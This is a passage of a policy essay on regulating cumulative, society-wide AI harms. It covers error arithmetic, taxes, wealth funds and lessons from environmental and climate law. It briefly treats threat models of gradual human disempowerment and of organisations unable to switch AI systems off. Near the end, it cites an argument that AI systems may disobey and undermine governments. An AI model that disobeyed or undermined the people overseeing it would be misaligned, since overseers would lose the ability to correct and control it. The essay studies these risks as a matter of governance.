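Imagine that ten firms use AI to decide who qualifies for a loan. Each makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. A few years later, better software has cut the error rate to 1%, but fifty firms now use it.

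| | Firms | Decisions per firm | Error rate | Errors per firm | Total decisions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Later | 50 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 5 million | 50,000 |

Each of the original firms has halved its error rate, and all fifty firms would comply with a law that limited errors to 2%. Yet the number of people whom the software has treated wrongly has risen from 20,000 to 50,000, because the number of decisions grew fivefold while the error rate only halved. The total falls only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of decisions grows.

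A regulator could bring the total back to 20,000 by lowering the permitted error rate to 0.4%. That would still be a performance standard for individual firms, but to set it, someone would have to count the decisions across all fifty firms and decide how many errors society should tolerate. If the number of decisions doubled again, the limit would have to fall to 0.2%. A firm could not work out its limit in advance from its own record, because the limit would depend on what every other firm was doing. A public body would have to calculate and publish it.

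Food regulation already deals with some harms that build up this way. Critch and Russell give the example of lead, which can slowly damage people's mental health even if the amount in any one meal is too small to notice. Regulators prevent this through rules on individual products. The conduct view can therefore handle accumulation when scientists know what amount of a substance is unsafe and regulators can measure the substance in each product.

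It is much harder when the effects feed back on one another. In another of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, employers use an algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to prioritise investigations, so they suspect and arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm then rates those people as even more likely to be arrested. An inspector who checked the algorithm's accuracy might be reassured, because its predictions would keep coming true.

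*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), which Heidi Lund wrote for Sweden's National Board of Trade, examines effects of this kind in the EU. It concerns AI systems that shape what people see, how they judge information and what they choose to do. A platform's choices about ranking or recommending content may each be lawful, while their combined effect across millions of users changes how people get information and how markets work. Lund argues that these gradual effects mostly escape EU rules because the rules are largely built around illegal content, technical risk and identifiable harm to individuals. In a Board interview about the analysis, she adds that such effects are difficult to link to a specific actor or breach of the law.

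The evidence here is much weaker than the arithmetic about errors. Lund cites research suggesting that AI can influence people's decisions, but she acknowledges that evidence connecting this influence to measurable effects on trade is limited. She gives good reasons to think the law would miss a large cumulative effect, but does not establish how large the effect is.

Kolt describes one way a society-wide effect could arise. An algorithm that recommends videos may be designed to maximise clicks, which it can do by showing people what they already like or by gradually changing their preferences to make them easier to predict. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push users towards extremes although nobody chose that goal. There is no error to count, since each user clicked on something they wanted to see.

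### Harm to society as a separate kind of harm

Some legal scholars think the law overlooks society-wide effects because it usually starts from an injured individual. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm damages one person's interests. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to a group's members. Societal harm damages an interest that society at large holds, beyond the interests of its individual members.

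Smuha illustrates individual, collective and societal harm with a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person whom the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm, and all the people it wrongly singles out suffer collective harm as a group. But everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people whom the system never scans or whom its bias would never affect. Damage to that interest is societal harm. She describes similar damage to democracy when political campaigns use personal data to manipulate voters, and to the rule of law when officials rely on software whose decisions they cannot properly check.

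I think the distinction changes little in practice except where no rule identifies the harmful act, as with the recommendation algorithm. A conduct rule that stopped police forces from using biased facial recognition, for example, would prevent all three kinds of harm at once. Smuha's definition is also hard to apply because it covers only *wrongful* damage to an interest. An act can be wrongful without being illegal, but if thousands of people lose their jobs to a better and cheaper product, it is unclear whether anyone has wronged society or the economy has merely changed.

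Her account of why individuals rarely enforce the law is more persuasive. She identifies three obstacles:

- The knowledge gap problem is that people often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, or cannot prove it, because they can't see how it works or how a company uses it.
- The threshold problem is that the harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of going to court. Nobody would sue over the $1 loss in the earlier example, although the losses add up to $100 million.
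- The egocentrism problem is that a person may agree to a practice in return for a personal benefit, even though it harms others. Somebody who gives an app personal data in exchange for a free service may help a campaign to target other voters who never agreed to anything.

These obstacles are harder to overcome because harm to society may appear only years after a system comes into use, and because many people may be involved. Several companies may have built parts of the system, different employees may have contributed to how an organisation uses it, and many organisations may use it at once. Even if everyone agreed that the result was bad, there might be no single decision that caused it, and if there were, it could be virtually impossible to find.

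However, these obstacles mostly affect lawsuits by individuals. A regulator can inspect a company without having lost money itself, and one user's consent need not bind it. Smuha's argument therefore supports public enforcement of conduct rules at least as strongly as it supports targets for society. The regulator would face a knowledge gap of its own only where inspecting companies one at a time could not reveal the problem.

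### What the law would do differently

Smuha takes her remedies from environmental law, which treats a clean environment as an interest everyone shares and does not rely only on injured individuals to defend it. One remedy is public oversight, which would require developers and deployers to meet specific standards and assess in advance how their systems might affect interests such as democracy and the rule of law. For example, before designing or buying an AI system to use in its decisions, a public authority would publish an assessment and let people comment on it. Independent auditors could check the system once it was in use.

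Another remedy is public monitoring, in which an agency collects independent information about how AI affects society over time. Smuha also wants procedural rights that do not require proof of personal harm. Anyone could ask for information about the AI systems that public authorities use, comment on plans for new ones, and go to court if an authority ignored the required assessment. She suggests exploring whether some of these rights should extend to private systems that shape public life, such as social media platforms.

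Most of these remedies would still work by imposing duties on identifiable organisations. Developers would write assessments, public authorities would answer requests, and courts would check whether they had done so. Only the monitoring agency would examine the condition of society directly. On this reading, the supposed alternative to conduct rules is largely a set of better conduct rules, plus an agency that checks whether they are enough.

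Others who worry about society-wide harm propose similar combinations. Kolt's first principle is that AI governance should aim to anticipate and reduce large-scale harm to society. He recommends using several kinds of regulation at once, so that if one fails the others still work, and testing new methods as they appear. His suggestions include protecting whistleblowers, requiring chip manufacturers and cloud providers to vet their customers, and paying outsiders who discover dangerous flaws. Critch and Russell argue that audits of individual companies will not be enough, because there may be no single company able to notice a harmful pattern in the interactions among many systems. They want one or more institutions to monitor the behaviour of algorithms worldwide, and suggest that companies could report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money.

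Lund argues that current EU rules are not designed for collective risks, but she does not propose a new law. She wants officials to recognise these risks explicitly, obtain more data from companies, and enforce existing rules on manipulation and on the risks that large online platforms pose to society. This is a reasonable first step where the existing rules are broad enough. It cannot fully answer her complaint that many of the practices are lawful, because an agency with more staff and data still needs a legal basis to act.

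A legal target could supply that basis. An agency that only monitored the loan decisions could report 20,000 errors one year and 50,000 a few years later without anyone having to respond. If the law set a limit of 20,000, the agency would have to tighten the rules for individual firms whenever the total exceeded it. The agency would be responsible for the result, as the central bank is for meeting its inflation goal, so the objection that no company can be responsible for the state of society does not defeat this version of the outcome view.

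A legal target for society-wide effects still has to be measurable. Smuha accepts that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but suggests dividing such broad interests into more concrete parts, as existing rule-of-law indices do. An agency might track how often courts overturn automated decisions or how long people wait for a human review. Each figure would capture only part of what people mean by the rule of law, and officials might start to improve the figures at the expense of the parts that aren't measured.

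Even a figure that is easy to count can mislead if it covers only AI. In the loan example, human staff may previously have made the 4 million decisions that the software later took over. If they got 3% wrong, their 120,000 errors and the software's 20,000 added up to 140,000, so the later total of 50,000 would be a great improvement. Total errors would have risen only if the staff had got fewer than 0.75% of those decisions wrong.

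Suppose the law limited AI errors to 20,000 and the software's error rate could not fall below 1%. Firms could use it for only 2 million decisions, and human staff would make the other 3 million, with 90,000 errors. The agency would meet its target, but total errors would rise from 50,000 to 110,000. A sensible target would have to count wrong decisions by both people and software, and the agency might find that training staff or simplifying the lending rules reduced them more than any rule about AI. Smuha herself concedes that many of these harms are not unique to AI and that remedies not specific to AI may sometimes work better.

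## The case for pursuing outcomes through general public policy

People who favour general public policy want governments to handle most of AI's effects on society themselves, through taxes, transfers, public investment and protection for exposed institutions, without having to establish that AI caused each one. When a government pays unemployment benefit, for example, officials check that the claimant is out of work, but they don't need to know whether a recession, a foreign competitor or an AI model ended the job.

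Suppose AI puts a million people out of work and the government pays each of them $30,000 a year. A 3% tax on $1 trillion of company profits would cover the $30 billion cost. Nobody would have to prove in court which developer caused which job loss. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, but that matters much less for a tax meant only to raise money than it did for the fine on all five developers.

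A tax on profits gives developers no reason to test their models more carefully, so it cannot replace safety rules. Tax-and-transfer policy works best on the distribution of income, because transfers change it directly. A benefit can replace a lost wage, but it doesn't replace the job or help someone treated unfairly by a court's software.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The clause is a voluntary private commitment, but it contains one of the most precise formulas for sharing AI profits, and a legislature could use the same formula for a tax.

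The amount a company pays depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In a talk on the idea, O'Keefe defined windfall profits as those above 1% of gross world product. The formula also requires small payments starting at 0.1%, to show that companies intend to honour the promise and to test whether the arrangement works. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

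The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

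The company would give away just under 10% of its profit that year.

A company might sign because it is so unlikely to earn such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of earning them, the expected cost of all future payments is about $650 million in present value, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

Because the formula applies to each company separately, the total payment falls sharply if several companies share the profits. Five companies earning $1 trillion each would all stay in the 1% band and owe $7.32 billion each. Together they would owe $36.6 billion, less than a tenth of what the single company owes, even though just as many people might have lost their jobs. If competition pushed prices down far enough, most of the gains would go to the developers' customers and there might be no windfall to share. O'Keefe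 and colleagues also worry that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying, and think careful drafting could only partly solve this problem.

"The Windfall Clause" concedes that taxing the profits might be better overall, but argues that a clause requires only a company's consent, whereas a major tax reform requires a political majority. Money paid under a clause could also go to people in any country, while governments spend most tax revenue at home. O'Keefe's contact address on the paper was at OpenAI, an obvious candidate to sign such a clause.

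The large payments are far off. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has been designing a global fund to receive such money, even the most profitable company's profits are several hundred billion dollars short of 1% of world output.

### Taxes and public funds

Several proposals from 2026 would raise money much sooner. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers often charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar it billed. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue. Developers could misreport how many tokens they sold, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count.

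The three Oxford researchers are partly concerned about public finances, because governments raise so much of their money from work. They cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the maximum is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 46% of GDP. If AI raised α to 0.9, the maximum would fall to 0.1 ÷ 1.05, or less than 10%. The government could lose most of this revenue when many more people needed support.

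Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, so as not to discourage investment. But employers that replace staff with AI are businesses, so the exemption would cover them. The tax could still raise revenue, but it would do little to make human workers more competitive, which is one of the paper's reasons for taxing automation.

Tom Steyer proposed almost the reverse as a candidate for governor of California. *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, from Bloomberg Tax, quotes his campaign as saying that his token tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers." He would put the revenue into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, but he gave no rate more specific than "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. Most proposals also lack detail. Legislators would have to define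 AI and specify whose use of it they are taxing. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers might not buy tokens from anyone.

Lawmakers could also correct taxes that already favour machines, which they could do without defining AI. If payroll tax is 10%, a worker on $50,000 costs the employer $55,000. Software that does the same job for $53,000 saves the employer $2,000, even though it costs $3,000 more than the worker's pay. According to PYMNTS, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has suggested that removing this kind of imbalance could work better than a new tax on computing.

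AI companies and their leaders have also made proposals. Amodei has backed a token tax. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, he has also written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, many people will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. OpenAI has suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Thomson Reuters reports that Musk has called for a universal income paid by government cheque.

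These companies have an interest in remedies that let them keep developing and selling their products. But Amodei is proposing taxes his own company would have to pay. Musk's plan would cost his company nothing extra unless the government financed it with a tax on AI.

The most ambitious plan is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they would pay in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026).

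Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion annually, or nearly 5% of the fund. Young technology companies tend to reinvest what they earn, so the fund might have to sell shares to keep up the payments. Their future profits are also uncertain. Prospect points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to turn a profit, and that many observers doubted Anthropic's claim to have made one in the second quarter of 2026. But a stake in AI companies would tend to be worth most if AI succeeded commercially, which is also when AI would be most likely to replace many workers.

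Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises practical objections. The bill also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so the government could end up with half of Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Issuing new shares to the government would dilute the stakes of existing investors, including the pension funds of the ordinary Americans whom Sanders wants to help. The new shares would also carry votes, so the government could influence the conduct of AI companies as an owner, without passing rules for developers.

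### Adaptation and resilience

Hospitals, schools, local governments and other affected parties can also make themselves less vulnerable to harm from AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing risks, finding possible responses, carrying out the appropriate ones and measuring how well they work. It calls a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to keep doing this. Planners use similar cycles to adapt to climate change, but AI changes quickly, and its use can lead to harm indirectly.

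Suppose a flaw in a hospital's records software would let an attacker lock doctors out. If the hospital repairs the flaw, this attack will fail whether the attacker uses a leading company's model, a free one from abroad or no AI at all. The repair works even if the hospital doesn't know who built the model and the country's laws don't reach the developer. Some AI coding systems can also find and fix such flaws automatically.

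Curl and Rozenshtein advise policymakers to strengthen defences like this where they can. Restricting what AI models can do may also remove useful abilities, and enforcing such restrictions tends to require more centralised power. They cite *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour policies that increase resilience and reduce uncertainty. But Curl and Rozenshtein accept that some dangers, such as nuclear weapons, have no adequate defence, which leaves governments to rely on deterrence and on limiting who has the weapons.

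Relying on resilience can also be unfair, because hospitals pay for repairs while developers profit from the models that made attacks easier. Poorer hospitals may not be able to afford the repairs. A government could deal with both problems by taxing AI profits and paying for repairs where they are most needed.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that a gradual loss of human control would come from many interacting systems. Because gradual changes like this have no single flaw to repair, much of the work would have to happen after developers release their models, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met.

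One practical measure is to keep alternatives to AI working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority to switch off a system but be unable to manage without it. Independent backup systems, tested plans for changing over and staff who keep their skills would make it easier to switch the system off. A benefits office could, for example, have its staff process some claims by hand every month.

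### Could AI weaken the governments that are supposed to help?

Taxes, transfers and publicly funded defences depend on a government that wants to help its citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because they need them. Elections make this dependence visible, but governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

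Applied to taxes and transfers, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does more of the work, so a growing share of income goes to the owners of AI systems and less goes to workers.
2. The government taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income.
3. Its revenue no longer depends much on citizens' work, while citizens depend on the government for their living.
4. AI also replaces many officials, police officers and soldiers. Fewer people are then in a position to refuse an unjust order, and better surveillance helps the government stop protests early.
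5. The government can now ignore citizens at little cost to itself. AI companies use their wealth to influence it, and the payments or the rights of citizens gradually shrink.

Redistribution might therefore solve an economic problem by making citizens more dependent on politicians. Kulveit and colleagues do include progressive taxes on AI revenue among their possible remedies. But they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would try to evade costly ones and countries that adopted them might fall behind. Sanders's fund could also give the government a financial reason to be lenient with the companies it half owned.

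Part of the evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Irwin and colleagues use the same comparison but overstate it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of how a government can provide a fairly high standard of living without giving citizens much political power. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't always leave citizens with little power.

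Irwin and colleagues reply that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Norway's experience gives this some support, since institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. But a later legislature can still repeal a tax or cut a payment. Giving each citizen a personal share in a fund might make cuts harder, because the government would have to take away something people already owned.

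Economic usefulness is not the only source of political influence. Many pensioners no longer work and live largely on state pensions, yet politicians in most democracies are wary of cutting their incomes because pensioners vote. They are an imperfect comparison for a population whose labour is no longer needed, though, because the same governments still need the work and taxes of everybody else, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs hardly anyone's labour.

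Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* considers only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise against it, and he thinks major social conflict is possible before AI has displaced most of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of this objection, arguing that people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to think that the future is less predictable than the paper implies, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

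*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian governments less secure, because AI systems have no real loyalty and might break the law or undermine the regime, and because automation would leave more citizens unemployed and angry. This is only limited reassurance. A system that disobeys a dictator might also disobey an elected government, and angry citizens would have to overcome any surveillance the regime still controlled.

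The objection applies to the other two positions as well. If a government has stopped caring about its citizens, it is unlikely to enforce safety rules against powerful developers or to meet a legal target for employment. Transfers differ because they could speed up this loss of concern by making citizens financially dependent on the state.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation, and how much democratic procedures still influence results. The first two measures would mainly show whether AI was replacing people. Critics could accept this and still deny that governments would stop listening to the public.

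A more direct test would be to follow several countries as the share of public revenue that comes from workers fell, say from 60% to 30%. Researchers could check whether policy still changed when voters changed their minds, and whether payments to citizens kept up with national income. If both were true, the case against relying on transfers would be much weaker. If governments became less responsive as the share fell, and did so most where AI had also taken over policing and administration, that would be strong evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The manual exercises at the benefits office would separately test whether people could still take work back from AI.

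Kulveit and colleagues think people could become richer for years while losing influence, so rising incomes alone would not rule out such a loss. They also don't know at what point the loss would become hard to reverse. A government that waited for clear statistical evidence of it might by then have little reason to act.

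## What environmental and financial law show about society-wide targets

Governments set targets for rivers, air and banking systems long before anyone proposed one for AI. Such a target changes what a factory or bank does only after someone works out how much each must contribute to meeting it. Some regulators have done this very well. In other cases, legislators or judges have decided that it was unworkable or that someone else had to do it.

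### Rivers before and after 1972

Until 1972, US federal law dealt with water pollution mainly through standards for the water itself. These standards set an acceptable level of pollution for a river, and officials could take legal action when pollution exceeded it. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. California State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons this approach had failed. The standards concerned "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes" of pollution, the federal government and the states shared responsibility for them awkwardly, and the enforcement procedures were cumbersome.

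Suppose ten factories each release 15 kg of phosphorus a day into a river that can safely take 100 kg. The river receives 150 kg and fails its standard, but it would still receive 135 kg if any one factory closed. Each factory could tell a court that the river would have failed even without that factory's phosphorus, much as the five developers could in the unemployment example.

Congress rewrote the law in 1972, after a Senate committee found the old programme "inadequate in every vital aspect". Since then, discharging a pollutant from a pipe or other identifiable outlet has required a permit, which limits how much of each substance the outlet may release. Regulators base the ordinary limits on what treatment technology can achieve. An inspector can sample the discharge and compare it with the permit without working out who else has polluted the river.

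If treatment brought each of the ten factories down to 8 kg, the river would carry 80 kg and meet its standard. If ten more factories then opened under the same limit, the river would carry 160 kg and fail, although every factory complied. Congress therefore kept the water quality standards as a second check. When the ordinary limits are not enough, a permit must include any stricter limit needed to meet the standard.

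For waters that still fail, states calculate what EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* defines as the most of a pollutant that can enter the water while it meets its standard. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.) The state divides this total among the sources and, according to EPA's *Developing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, allows for the seasons and a margin of safety:

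total load = shares for outlets + shares for other sources + margin of safety

In the example with ten factories, the state might keep 10 kg as a margin, allow nearby farms 40 kg and give each factory 5 kg. Regulators can write the 5 kg limit into each factory's permit. But rain washes fertiliser directly off fields rather than through a pipe, and the federal act requires no permit for that. *Water*, an archived EPA guide, describes these totals as "not self-implementing". If the farms release 70 kg, the river will carry 120 kg even if every factory complies with its permit.

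The 1972 act also declared a national goal of ending all discharges of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. No particular company or agency was responsible for achieving that goal, and factories and sewage plants still discharge pollutants under permits.

### San Francisco v. EPA

In 2019 regulators tried to make a single discharger responsible for the quality of the water it discharged into. San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and stormwater together, and heavy rain can send untreated overflow into the Pacific. The plant's new permit forbade any discharge that contributed to a violation of the ocean's water quality standards. It also forbade the plant to create pollution or a nuisance as California law defines them, and the city had to work out for itself how to meet both conditions.

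The city challenged both conditions, with support from mining, farming and oil refining groups. In March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the conditions exceeded the EPA's authority. SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* lists the vote as 5–4.

The law firm WilmerHale's *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025) sets out the reasoning in Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion. Alito took the word "limitation" to mean a restriction that comes from outside. An order to do certain things fits that meaning. The New Republic quotes him as arguing that when a permit names only the result, the restriction comes from the permit holder's own plan.

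He also argued that in 1972 Congress had stopped holding polluters liable for the quality of the water, and that the San Francisco permit would have brought that liability back.

Alito also relied on the "permit shield", under which anyone who follows a permit counts as complying with the act. The shield would offer little protection if a city could carry out every specific instruction and still face heavy penalties because the water got worse. Finally, dozens or even hundreds of dischargers may share one body of water, and the act contains no method for dividing responsibility among them. Alito found it hard to believe that Congress wanted this kind of liability but left out a way to divide it.

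Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. She thought that a limitation was just a restrictive condition, and that people often attach such conditions to results. For example, a college may limit scholarships to students who maintain a minimum grade average. A permit holder could challenge a particular condition as too vague or unreasonable. She also worried that the EPA often lacks the information to write detailed limits, and that gathering it can take a very long time. In that case, a broad condition may be better than refusing a permit and shutting down a city's sewers.

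Ellen Kohler points out in *Shifting the Burden of Dirty Waters* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that Oceanside was the only plant discharging into that part of the ocean. There was therefore no need to divide blame among many polluters, though the city argued that many other factors affect water quality. Oceanside was in a similar position to a single dominant AI developer, for which a duty to produce an outcome looks most feasible. The Court still rejected the duty, because it was interpreting a statute that covers every permit.

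The ruling concerns the meaning of one statute, so Congress could reverse it by amending that statute. The failure of the old water law is better evidence for the conduct view, because under that law the government had tried to establish a polluter's liability from the condition of a river.

The decision leaves the regulator to convert water-quality targets into requirements for each plant. Silverman's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrowly Construes Permitting Program Under the Clean Water Act* explains that the majority accepted that a limitation need not be a number, so the EPA can still order a plant to follow specified practices. Alito was confident that the agency had the expertise and resources. Kohler doubts it, because wastewater contains more and more drugs, microplastics and other compounds, and plant managers understand their own systems better than the EPA does. Inside Climate News' *Supreme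 Court Puts Another Limit on the EPA's Ability to Protect Water* adds that the Trump administration wanted to cut the agency's budget by 65%. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty in converting societal targets into requirements for developers and users.

### From national air standards to individual chimneys

The US Clean Air Act keeps a legal target for the air itself but makes the states responsible for reaching it. The process has five main steps:

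1. The EPA sets a national limit on the concentration of each common pollutant in outdoor air, at a level that protects public health. In 2015 it set the limit for ozone at 70 parts per billion.
2. Monitoring stations show which areas exceed the limit.
3. Each state writes a plan for meeting the limit and submits it to the EPA for approval.
4. The state puts the plan into effect through rules and permits for power stations, factories and other sources.
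5. If the plan is inadequate, the EPA can impose its own, and the state may lose federal highway money.

A factory has to follow only its permit and the rules that apply to it. If the city's air is still bad, the state has to revise its plan and may tighten the factory's emissions limit. Supporters of legal targets for AI want a very similar arrangement.

Turning an air-quality target into limits on emissions can require a lot of science. Most ozone pollution forms in the air when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapours, so a state has to model how much a cut in those gases would lower the ozone. A legal target keeps pressure on officials but doesn't guarantee that they will meet it. US emissions of the main air pollutants fell by more than 70% between 1970 and 2020 while the economy grew, but the Los Angeles area still exceeds the ozone limit.

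Someone also has to decide who makes the cuts. Suppose two states send pollution into a third, 6 units from the first and 3 from the second, and the total has to fall by 3. If each state cuts in proportion to its contribution, the first removes 2 units and the second 1. But if the first has already fitted the cheap filters, it might cost far less for the second to remove all 3. In *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to take costs into account in this way because the statute didn't prescribe a method, so the EPA didn't have to prove in court that its division was the only fair one.

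### A cap on sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress directly capped the total sulphur dioxide that coal-fired power stations could emit, because it was causing acid rain. The cap would eventually be 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The programme's first phase began in 1995 and the second in 2000.

The government issued allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Existing power stations got most of them free, under formulas based largely on how much fuel they had burned in the late 1980s. Owners had to measure emissions continuously and hand over enough allowances to cover each year's total. An owner who fell short paid $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to make up the excess later.

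Owners could also trade allowances. Suppose two stations each emit 100 tons and receive 60 allowances, and that removing a ton costs the first station $100 and the second $500. If each cuts 40 tons, their combined emissions fall to 120 tons at a total cost of $24,000. If the first cuts 80 tons and sells 40 allowances to the second, emissions fall to the same level for $8,000.

A new power station had to get its allowances from the existing supply, so the total number of allowances stayed the same however many stations opened. This avoids the problem in the earlier loan example, where the agency had to recalculate every firm's permitted error rate whenever the number of decisions grew.

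Emissions from the power stations fell from almost 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2004, even though the stations were generating more electricity from coal. Emissions dropped below the final cap in 2007 and reached about 5 million tons in 2010. The cap caused only part of this decline, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from the western states more attractive, and stricter rules and cheap natural gas contributed much to the later falls. The cap also limited only the tonnage emitted, and some damaged lakes recovered slowly because the surrounding soil had lost the minerals that neutralise acid.

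### A state and an oil company

Dutch climate cases show that it matters who has to meet a target. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental foundation Urgenda, that required the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court based this duty on human rights law. Climate scientists had estimated that developed countries as a group needed to cut emissions by 25% to 40%, and the court held the state to the bottom of that range. It rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small a share of the global total to matter.

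The state still had to turn the percentage into duties for others. For example, it closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam earlier than planned. Emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of a mild winter and the pandemic.

In 2021 a lower court imposed a similar target on a company. In a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, the court ordered Shell to cut emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030. The target included emissions from customers burning Shell's oil and gas, called scope 3 emissions, which make up most of the total.

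The Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned the order in November 2024. According to the law firm Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, the court held that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, arising from human rights and an unwritten standard of care, but refused to impose the 45% reduction. Milieudefensie emphasises the part of the ruling that recognises this duty, including the finding that large polluting companies must contribute adequately to the Paris climate goals. Without a required percentage, it is hard to tell what would breach the duty.

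According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), one of two reasons for refusing an order on scope 3 emissions was that the 45% was a global average, while countries and industries need to cut at different speeds and there was no agreed figure for oil and gas. A target for total emissions doesn't determine each company's share. If two companies emit 100 units each and their total has to fall by 45%, both could cut 45 units, or one could cut 20 and the other 70. A company might even increase its own emissions while reducing the world's, by selling more gas to power stations that had previously burned coal.

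The second reason is that other companies could buy and resell the oil and gas that Shell gave up, so the order would achieve nothing. That is true only if they would replace all of it. If Shell sold 100 fewer units and its rivals sold 80 more, world sales would still fall by 20. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, Milieudefensie also accuses Shell of contradicting itself by arguing both that a cut would endanger energy supplies and that rivals would replace the lost sales. The two arguments are consistent if rivals would replace only part of the cut, but the more they would replace, the weaker the argument about energy supplies becomes.

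Milieudefensie has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the parties in May 2026. Its lawyer Roger Cox argues, in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, that the appeal judges should have treated the differing scientific estimates as a range and picked a percentage within it, as happened in Urgenda's case. The comparison is imperfect because the range in that case applied to a group of states, including the Netherlands. Unlike Shell, which can change only its own business, a state can make rules for every company on its territory.

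Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), published on a website critical of Shell, reports that the case was still pending on 13 October 2026. A ruling is likely in spring 2027, according to *Shell vs Milieudefensie* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Courts elsewhere may disagree with the judges in The Hague. In June 2026 a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). According to Milieudefensie, the court rejected the claim that a duty on one oil company would be ineffective.

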